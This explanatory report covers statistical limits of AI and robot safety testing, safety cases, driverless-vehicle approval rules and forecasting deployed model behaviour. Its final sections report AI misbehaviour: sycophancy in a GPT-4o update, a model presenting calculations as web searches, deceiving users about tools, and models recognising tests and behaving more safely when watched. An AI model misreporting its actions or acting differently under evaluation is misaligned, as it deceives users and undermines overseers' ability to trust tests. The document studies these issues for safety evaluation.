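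A small trial that finds "no significant difference" does not show that the robot is better than the alternative, or even as good. With 100 deliveries each, the estimated difference would be uncertain by about six percentage points in either direction, so the robot could be noticeably worse. Comparisons between AI models have the same problem. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a well-known set of 520 harmful prompts has only a 22.6% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

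The "no worse" standard suits a system with some other advantage, such as being available at three in the morning. If a system brings new dangers and no such advantage, it makes sense to require it to perform better.

### Hazards, scenarios and dangerous capabilities

Risk testing begins with a list of hazards, or ways the system could hurt somebody. Testers turn each hazard into scenarios. For "The robot spills hot liquid on a visitor", the robot might carry tea round a corner while someone stands in the hall. Five postures, four speeds, three levels of light and three loads give 180 combinations, so testers usually have to sample. They then count how often the robot fails. If a hazard is missing from the list, it will also be missing from the scenarios and the failure rate, as happened with the kneeling neighbour.

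Tests for dangerous capabilities check whether a model can do something at all, such as break into a computer network or help someone make a weapon. One success that testers can reproduce is strong evidence that it can. Failure is harder to interpret because the testers may not have tried hard enough. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, in which the same testers try their method on a model known to have the capability.

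If their method succeeds in 90% of attempts on dangerous models and 10% on acceptable ones, a single failed attempt cuts the odds that the new model is dangerous to one ninth of what they were. If it succeeds in 85% of attempts on acceptable models instead of 10%, a failed attempt cuts the odds only to two thirds. Kaur adds that each independent campaign should count as one trial, even if an expert tries a hundred prompts in it, adjusting each in light of the last.

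### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has an unknown probability p of failing in each run. The probability of one clean run is 1 − p, and the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the runs are independent. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability equal to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

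The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The result is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a test with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A system that people use a million times a day could fail about 3,000 times a day and still pass such a test. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million takes about 30 million runs without a failure. A single failure in n runs raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

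If the home-care robot's 20,000 simulated days contained no collisions, the upper limit on its collision rate is one in about 6,700 days. At that rate, the agency's fleet of 300 robots would have a collision about every 22 days. A single accident in the first four months is well within that limit, so it would not show that the test result was wrong.

Kaur finds that passing 520 prompts without a failure is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, since a model with that rate would pass them all only 0.5% of the time. But a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass them all 59% of the time, so benchmarks of this size are far too small for rare catastrophes, though adequate for common failures.

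### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but simulated days often are not, because many may take place in the same virtual flat. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the laboratory used 200 flats for 100 days each, and the correlation was 0.1, its 20,000 days would count as about 1,800 independent days. The upper limit would rise to one collision in about 600 days, or one every two days across the fleet. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but it at least shows that ignoring the correlation makes the upper limit too low.

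It also assumes that the trials match the conditions of real use. If visitors kneel in real halls but never in virtual ones, a million virtual days without a collision give no upper bound on how often the robot hits a kneeling visitor. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts had little in common with ordinary use, although they may be closer to what attackers write.

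*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from OpenAI for drawing trials from real use. The researchers take conversations that users had with the previous model, remove the last answer and have the new model write its own. With about 700,000 conversations, they expected to detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in more than about 0.003% of cases, assuming their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear at all. The method also needs a previous model with many users, which the maker of a first home-care robot doesn't have.

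Attackers also break the assumption. Ordinary users might write a given prompt only once in ten million conversations, but that rarity offers little protection if someone finds the prompt and posts it online.

Finally, readers of a test result must know what counted as a trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited AI developers' reports of zero or near-zero failures. One result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while another counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. Some reports gave no number of trials, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. A law could easily fix this by requiring developers to report the number of independent trials, the number of failures and how they chose the cases.

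### Learning about rarer failures

Nobody can run 30 million supervised days with a robot, and even simulating them may be too expensive. One alternative is to test hard cases far more often than they occur, then adjust the results for how rare they are. Suppose a visitor kneels in the hall on one day in 1,000. The laboratory simulates 10,000 days with a kneeling visitor and records 50 collisions, a rate of 0.5%. Multiplying by 1/1,000 gives five such collisions per million ordinary days. Finding 50 of them by simulating ordinary days would have taken about ten million days.

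Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the idea to language models, which may answer the same question differently each time. When they sampled one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. To estimate such rare events with less computation, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each harmful answer by p/q, where p is its probability under the original model and q its probability under the altered one. An answer that is 1,000 times more likely under the altered model therefore counts as one thousandth of a failure.

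This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But testers need access to the model's weights and an automated judge that can recognise harmful answers. Small changes in wording also had a large effect on the probability of a harmful answer. For one request, rewording raised the estimate from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

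Testers without access to the weights can approach a rare failure in stages. They run a sample, keep the worst tenth, generate similar cases, and repeat. After four rounds, the remaining cases have a probability of about one in 10,000. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this approach on twelve models to estimate how often prompts cause extremely long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. An ordinary search for bad prompts would find examples without measuring how likely they are. The probabilities depend heavily on how the researchers generate prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

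The other way to learn about rare failures is to extrapolate from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability p that the model will respond to each test query with the harmful behaviour. It converts each p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. If the line continues beyond the test data, the highest expected score rises by the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

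For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1.1% chance of producing a harmful answer and the worst in 1,000 has a 6.6% chance. Their scores are about −1.5 and −1.0. Extending the line gives scores of −0.5 for the worst in 10,000 and 0 for the worst in 100,000, which correspond to chances of 19% and 37%. A developer could predict these higher risks even though no test query had produced a harmful answer more than 7% of the time.

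To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For efficiency, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the tests, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

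Those tests drew both samples from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and it underestimated the worst case for all eleven models. One possible cause is that a small sample contains none of some rare but especially dangerous kind of prompt, so its highest scores don't reflect the risk from that kind. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast, though they acknowledge that training on a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk. For now, a high forecast is a good reason to delay a release, but a low one is only a weak reason to approve it.

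### How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with one overall claim and divides it into smaller claims that somebody can check. For the home-care robot, the overall claim might be that 300 robots, in flats of a described kind and below a stated speed, will injure no more than one visitor a year. It would depend on at least five others:

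1. The hazard list is complete enough. The evidence could include accident records from home care and a supervised trial in real homes.
2. The failure rate for each hazard is below a stated limit. This is where the clean runs, reweighted samples and forecasts belong.
3. The virtual flats resemble real ones closely enough for the results to carry over.
4. The robots in use match the version that passed, and nobody can raise their speed.
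5. If one of these claims is wrong, somebody will notice and be able to stop the robots.

Laying the argument out like this makes its weak points easier to find. The missing kneeling visitor undermines the first claim. The model company's update and the agency's change of speed undermine the fourth, and no number of test runs without failures would have fixed that.

Safety cases often go wrong when they combine safeguards. Suppose the robot's camera misses a person once in 100 encounters and its touch sensor also fails once in 100. If the failures are independent, both will happen together once in 10,000 encounters. But if both tend to happen when the robot is moving fast, the figure could be as high as one in 100. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, therefore uses the higher figure unless there is evidence of independence.

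For harms too rare to measure, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger benchmarks. For example, a cup with a locking lid would make serious burns unlikely however often the robot bumped into someone, and an engineer could verify that in an afternoon.

### Setting the pass mark

The regulator should fix the pass mark in advance, as in a drug trial. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) used a tolerance of 20% for the rate of false acceptances. The system passed because it made no false acceptances in 20 trials, which gives an upper confidence limit of 13.9%. A 20% tolerance would be far too high for injuries, but readers can see what the result does and does not establish.

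The consequences of a wrong decision can determine how strict a test should be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator considers approving an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, the regulator should require 915 trials without a failure. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it should require about 92,000.

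This calculation adds all harms into a single total, but different people may suffer them. Suppose that in a year the 300 robots would prevent 30 falls among clients and injure three visitors, while human carers doing the same work would injure one visitor. The total favours approval, and the case for it is serious, because refusing the robots would mean 30 more falls among elderly people. But the visitors, unlike the clients, neither chose the robots nor benefit from them. A regulator who looks only at the total could approve almost any risk to bystanders if enough customers gained.

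A reasonable compromise is to set a separate limit on the risk to bystanders, such as the risk they already face from human carers, and to weigh total benefits against total harms only for systems that stay below it. The robot maker would then have to slow the robot down or improve its recognition of people, even if clients had to wait longer for their tea. To be cautious, the regulator should compare the upper limit of the estimated harm with the lower limit of the estimated benefit.

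Such a ceiling requires more testing. Three hundred robots operate for 109,500 robot-days a year, so showing that they will injure no more than one visitor a year takes about 330,000 simulated days without an injury. That is over sixteen times as many days as the laboratory ran.

Compensation can reduce the unfairness of a broken wrist, because the people who gain from the robot can pay the person it hurts, but it cannot do so for a death. *R-BED* therefore rejects the idea that a small expected value makes an irreversible harm acceptable. Every useful machine carries some risk of killing someone, so a regulator cannot demand zero risk. It can, however, set a much lower ceiling on the risk of death than on the risk of injury, and refuse to trade deaths against convenience.

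## What do driverless-vehicle rules show about approval based on simulation?

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, sets an indicative target of at most one death per ten million hours of operation. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it. By the formula for a clean record, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death to show that its vehicles met the target. A hundred vehicles driving day and night would take 34 years to accumulate those hours.

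### Why road tests are not enough

Kalra and Paddock made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They started from a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no more deadly, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. With 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock, that would take 12.5 years. By the same formula, a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

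The company would also have replaced the software many times before it finished road testing. A simulator can run the latest version through years of driving in a short time, and it can make a virtual child step out from behind a parked van ten thousand times without endangering anybody. Regulators therefore accept simulated tests as part of the evidence, but they have to find out whether the virtual child, van and brakes behave enough like real ones.

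### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems, the hardware and software that do all the driving. The two sets have matching technical requirements but different legal effects. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States and China. Members of the 1998 treaty are expected to start bringing the rules into national law, but a country can decline if it gives its reasons in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

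Regulation No. 185 is due to enter into force around the end of January 2027, so in December 2026 no manufacturer can yet hold an approval under it. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the treaty's members on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. Reports differ on the date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave one about a month after the vote, while CLEPA, the European car suppliers' association, expected late 2026 or early 2027 in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026).

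The Global Technical Regulation has been in the UN's registry since 24 June. Twelve members, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for it and three abstained, according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page from a database of vehicle rules. The regulation has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law. China is preparing a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions.

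Under both sets of rules, the manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding hazards, controlling changes and correcting faults throughout the life of the product. Auditors check this system. The manufacturer must then test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and present the results in a safety case, whose main claim is that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report serious events, and each vehicle must carry a recorder.

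Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This has advantages, because a driverless lorry on a motorway and a driverless shuttle on a campus face different dangers, and a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. But a safety case is an argument, which is harder to judge than a test score. Two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car, and under the 1958 treaty a strict country would generally have to recognise an approval from a lenient one. Officials are writing guidance to make decisions more consistent, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that the forum will not vote on it before March 2027,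 after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect.

The closest thing to a pass mark is that the system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. The draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs treats this phrase as a general comparison, and each manufacturer has to explain how it applies it. A manufacturer could compare the system with a reference driver or with a set of expected behaviours, and the draft has no single preferred method.

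The choice of driver matters because average crash figures include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose careful drivers have half as many injury crashes as the average. A system with 30% fewer than average would then have 40% more than a careful driver. It would make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers, but would still fail the UN standard.

### How a simulation becomes credible

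The EU regulation sets out in detail how a manufacturer must show that its simulator is good enough to be used as evidence that, for example, a driverless minibus stops for pedestrians in the rain.

The company first records what the simulator is meant to show, what assumptions are built into it and where it stops being reliable. For example, the simulator may reproduce rain but not the glare of headlights on a wet road. A late amendment to the UN rules added a similar duty, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises as documenting the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain (the set of linked programs that produces a result). The EU rules also require the company to keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence for the approval, so that an inspector can trace a result to the program that produced it.

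Next, the company looks for faults in the simulator. It checks for programming and rounding errors and searches for combinations of inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour. It also changes the inputs slightly to see which affect the results most. If a small loss of tyre grip turns a safe stop into a collision, the company needs to measure grip very accurately.

The company then drives the real minibus through a set of scenarios and compares the results with simulations of the same scenarios. It can compare how often the sensors detect the pedestrian, when the brakes come on, and the vehicle's speed and position from moment to moment. It has to define how closely the results must match and explain why that is close enough for the purpose. The company may check the camera, the vehicle and the surroundings separately or all together. Checking them together is safer, because a camera that detects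 the pedestrian slightly late and brakes that respond slightly late may each be within tolerance but together cause a collision.

The remaining uncertainty becomes a safety margin. If real stopping distances differ from the simulated ones by up to 0.8 metres, a simulated stop half a metre short of the pedestrian should not count as a pass.

Finally, the company gives the approval authority a "simulation handbook" that documents all this. The authority assesses it and may run its own physical tests of the simulator. It cannot approve a vehicle on simulation alone, and must carry out or witness a minimum set of tests with the real vehicle on a track and on the road. The UN rules also provide for confirmatory track tests, but under the late amendment the conditions apply when an authority conducts or requires such tests, which suggests that the tests are not automatic.

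The procedure still depends heavily on the manufacturer, which chooses the scenarios, the measurements and the tolerance. The EU regulation even leaves the judgement of the simulation team's expertise to the manufacturer and bars the authority from substituting its own, which is a strange choice after the 737 MAX.

A good match between simulation and reality also doesn't show that the company simulated the right situations. This procedure would not have put a kneeling visitor in the home-care robot's virtual flats. But it would have made the laboratory list the postures it had compared with real ones, and a regulator who saw only standing and falling people on the list could have asked about the others.

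### How the EU rules differ

The EU regulation has the same main parts as the UN rules but sets more specific pass marks. At speeds of up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, so the manufacturer cannot prepare the vehicle for one known test. The road tests include temporary changes such as cones and maintenance works.

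Approval applies only within the vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. These may include the area, type of road, time of day and weather. The vehicle must recognise when it is about to leave this domain and stop safely when it reaches the boundary.

Once the authority is satisfied, the regulation treats the remaining risk as acceptable for putting the vehicle into service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for the vehicle's safety throughout its life. The certificate for the safety management system lasts no more than three years. The manufacturer must report injury crashes to the authorities without delay and other serious events, such as driving outside the permitted domain, within a month. It must also show every year that the vehicles' performance is consistent with the assessment made before release, which is a useful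 check on the simulator. If the virtual minibus had to brake hard once in 1,000 km and the real one does so five times in the same distance, either the streets or the vehicle must differ from the model.

The EU has also kept numbers low. It has allowed driverless vehicles onto the market since 2022, but with a limit of 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting that limit, starting with cars that park themselves. These cars may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with a person or obstacle in their path. The amendment did not change the rules on simulation credibility.

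The parking tests place the "smallest relevant object" behind bends and at the tops and bottoms of ramps. But the manufacturer specifies that object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A company whose cars could not detect a crawling toddler might therefore test them with something larger. If the authority notices, it can prevent this by demanding extra scenarios.

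### Waymo's record on the road

Driverless taxis from Waymo, an Alphabet company, have far more experience than any vehicle approved under the European scheme, but they do not operate under the UN rules, so their record is not evidence of how well those rules work. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and states such as California issue permits to operate driverless cars.

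Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Outsiders can compare the crash counts with reports that companies file with the federal regulator, but the mileage comes from Waymo, and the result depends on how comparable the human drivers are. But even if careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as average ones, Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer than the careful drivers.

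The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 270 million miles, and probably fewer on city streets. Even with no deaths, that distance would barely meet RAND's standard, and Waymo's software has changed repeatedly over those miles.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Fortune, several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Seven days later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that Waymo had also issued two safety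 recalls by the end of the month, one of which had no fix yet.

The freeway incident is consistent with the crash figures. A system can be much safer than people on average and still do something that almost no sober driver would do, such as try to pass a police roadblock. Because nobody was hurt, the incident would not appear in a count of injury crashes. A fleet that shares its software can also make the same mistake many times in one night, whereas when one person misreads a closure, other drivers may still read it correctly.

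The EU's road tests include roadworks and instructions from officers, but they might not have caught this fault, because an inspector can try only a few arrangements of cones and a city produces new ones every week. The fault also remained even though Waymo had, by its own account, driven billions of simulated miles. The state's power to withdraw permission for one type of road while leaving the rest of the service running limited the damage. An authority can do that only if it hears about incidents quickly and has divided its permission into parts.

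### Who pays in Britain

Britain decided who should compensate the victims of driverless cars before it had a system for approving the cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the injured person, who doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

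The insurer can pay less if the victim's own carelessness contributed to the accident. It owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident happened entirely because that person let the car drive itself when that was inappropriate. A policy may exclude injuries to a policyholder who made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update that he should have known was critical to safety. If a bystander is injured because of such a change, the insurer generally pays her and recovers the money from the policyholder.

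The neighbour would have been much better off under a rule like this. The insurer would have paid her for her broken wrist, and then the insurer, not she, would have had to work out which firm was to blame. An insurer also has lawyers and engineers, and sees enough claims to notice patterns. But the scheme works because drivers already have to carry motor insurance. Insurance isn't compulsory for home robots, so a legislature that wanted to copy the scheme would have to make it compulsory first.

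Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a company's vehicle before it can legally drive itself, and the company becomes the "authorised self-driving entity" responsible for how it drives. While the system is in control, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. That person must still take over when the car properly signals them to, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator takes on those duties.

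If an authorised car drives badly, the government can fine the company, order it to correct the fault, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company also commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information it had to provide. The insurer still pays the victim first, so the 2024 Act does not require an injured person to sue a software company.

The Act requires safety principles based on careful and competent human drivers, similar to the UN benchmark. In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with trials of passenger services before then. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, a researcher who worked on the UN rules, expects Britain to be one of the first countries to apply them.

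### What carries over to general-purpose models

Much of this would work for other kinds of AI. A developer that tests an AI agent on a closed computer network could document the network's limits the way a carmaker documents its simulator. For example, it might record that the simulated bank never rejects a payment and that the simulated colleagues always answer their email. It could then compare how the agent behaves there and in a supervised trial on real systems. Audits and incident reports would work here too.

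The EU's rule on recorders would be especially useful for home-care robots. It requires each recorded event to identify the software version running at the time. Under such a rule, the neighbour's lawyers could at least have established whether the model company's update was running when the robot hit her.

The operational design domain is much harder to transfer to general-purpose models. An engineer can list the roads and weather in which a minibus may drive, and the minibus can check most of them with its sensors. A person using a chatbot can move from a recipe to a question about poisons in one sentence. A general-purpose model also does not always have an equivalent of pulling over. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them worse off than if it had finished.

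The human benchmark is also hard to apply to language models. Decades of crash statistics show how often people injure each other on the road, but nobody has comparable figures on human error for all the tasks a language model does, and no single person is competent at all of them. Regulators would need a different comparison for each use, such as a nurse for medical advice or an accountant for tax returns.

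In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) conclude that existing rules for industrial robots and driverless vehicles do not cover all the risks of machines that combine general-purpose AI with a body. Current robot rules are poorly suited to systems that act with great autonomy and keep learning. A model trained in simulation can also fail to act as intended in the physical world, a problem known as the "reality gap". Perlo and colleagues still recommend mandatory testing and certification. The vehicle rules offer a starting point for machines with a limited job. A regulator could define the kinds of flat in which the home-care robot may work, and require it to stop and call the agency when it encounters anything else.

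## How well do simulated tests predict behaviour in use?

Simulated tests can predict behaviour after release fairly well, but they can also be badly wrong. In a large comparison at OpenAI, Williams and colleagues forecast how often new chatbots would misbehave and checked the forecasts against real use. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5, and the worst forecast for the newest model was off by a factor of 21.

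A system that passed its test may behave differently in use for four reasons:

- The simulation left something out, as the virtual flats left out kneeling visitors.
- Users do things that the test's authors did not expect, such as telling a robot to hurry while it carries hot tea.
- The system changes after the test. The home-care robot changed twice, when the model company sent its update and when the care agency raised the speed.
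- The system recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. This problem arises mainly with language models.

The remedy depends on why a simulated test failed to predict behaviour in use. A better simulator does not help if a later update changed the model's behaviour, and a second test adds little if the model detects that both are tests.

### Two failures after good test results

In 2021, hundreds of US hospitals were using software from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic patient records, to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers rate such software by the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. A probability of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis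 Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found 0.63. The software missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all patients.

Epic issued a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. In 2024, another Michigan team found that the original version's accuracy fell to about 0.47 when they counted only the scores it gave before doctors began to suspect sepsis. The software had apparently been picking up signs that doctors were already worried, such as the tests they ordered. Counting those late warnings in a validation makes the software look useful even though doctors learn nothing new from them.

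A chatbot can also do well in tests and then fail in use. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o after good results in standard tests and in trials with a small share of users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI said that it had no specific test for flattery, and that it had released the update even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

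### Forecasts compared with real use

Williams and colleagues made the forecasts by replaying users' old conversations through each new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from real use, but for the earlier models they reconstructed what the method would have predicted.

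OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of how often a model would misbehave had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a model misbehaved in 10 of every 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 7. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. A more conventional test, which used prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models, did so in 7 of 13.

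For GPT-5.4, the new method's forecasts were no more accurate overall than simply assuming that rates of misbehaviour would stay the same as the previous model's. That assumption came closer for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The new method did better where rates changed a lot, which is where a regulator most needs a forecast, but nobody knows beforehand which rates those will be.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents the calculation as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later observed 35.2. If a regulator had set a limit of 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed the test and then produced more than three times the permitted number.

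To find out why forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's conversations through GPT-5.4. This kept the users' side identical, so any difference from real use had to come from the simulation. They also measured how much the forecasts changed when they used conversations with the older model instead. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because a developer can improve its simulator more easily than it can predict what people will do. But these models were closely related and did much the same job, and Williams and colleagues warn that people might use a model with very different abilities in different ways.

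Simulation is hardest for agents, because each action can change the files and services that later actions depend on. The OpenAI team took about 120,000 coding tasks from the company's staff and had a second model imitate the tools. The team then asked a third model to pick the real run from a pair. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the second model the original run, a copy of the code from that day, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

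An outside tester does not have the private user conversations that the developer holds. When Williams and colleagues instead used a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. A regulator could therefore run a rough version of this test without the developer's data, but the test would be better if the law gave the regulator access to recent conversations with personal details removed.

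### What past users cannot show

Replayed conversations contain only what people asked of the old system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists several things this record omits, including difficult work that staff sent elsewhere and requests that users never made because the old system was too slow. If clients never asked last year's robot for help on the stairs because it could not climb them, replaying their requests will not show how a robot that can climb behaves on stairs.

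Tests on simulated people also give weak evidence when the risk depends on how real people react. Anthropic tested whether a variant of its model Mythos 5.1, without the usual refusals, could run an influence campaign. The variant's score fell within the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. Testing on real people would give stronger evidence, but it would mean trying to manipulate them.

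### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to show the model a record of a conversation and ask whether the record comes from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 records, 413 of them from tests. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the scale used for the sepsis software. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors.

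Williams and colleagues found a much sharper contrast, with GPT-5.2 labelling at least 98.9% of the records from every conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, made many of the tests easy to recognise. The model labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones, which strongly supports building tests from real use.

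Both studies asked the model directly, so they show what it can work out when prompted, not what it registers while doing a task. Some models mention a test in their written reasoning without being asked, and Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does so significantly more often than earlier models. But a model that never mentions a test may still have recognised one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models whose weights are public. Each model's internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary conversations, yet at least 93.9% of its answers to the test prompts gave no sign of recognition. The internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test.

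*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool trained to translate a model's internal activity into sentences. The researchers used it on Claude Opus 4.6 in 16 evaluations. In 10 of them, its output showed signs that the model recognised the test in more than 5% of the records, and in 7 of those 10 the model had never mentioned a test. As a check, they ran the tool on 50 real coding sessions. It flagged two, and both were conversations about designing tests. The tool sometimes invents details, so its results are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognises one. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound like real requests, signs of recognition became rarer or stayed at the same level in all 11.

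### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models and reasoning models recognise tests more often and behave more safely when they do. This correlation could arise even if recognition does not affect behaviour, because a crudely dangerous request is both easy to recognise as a test and easy to refuse. Experiments that suppress the recognition and leave the request unchanged provide stronger evidence of an effect.

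Researchers suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested by finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies this recognition and subtracting it while the model works. Hua and colleagues (2025) checked the technique on a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the adjustment made the model behave during a test as it did with real users.

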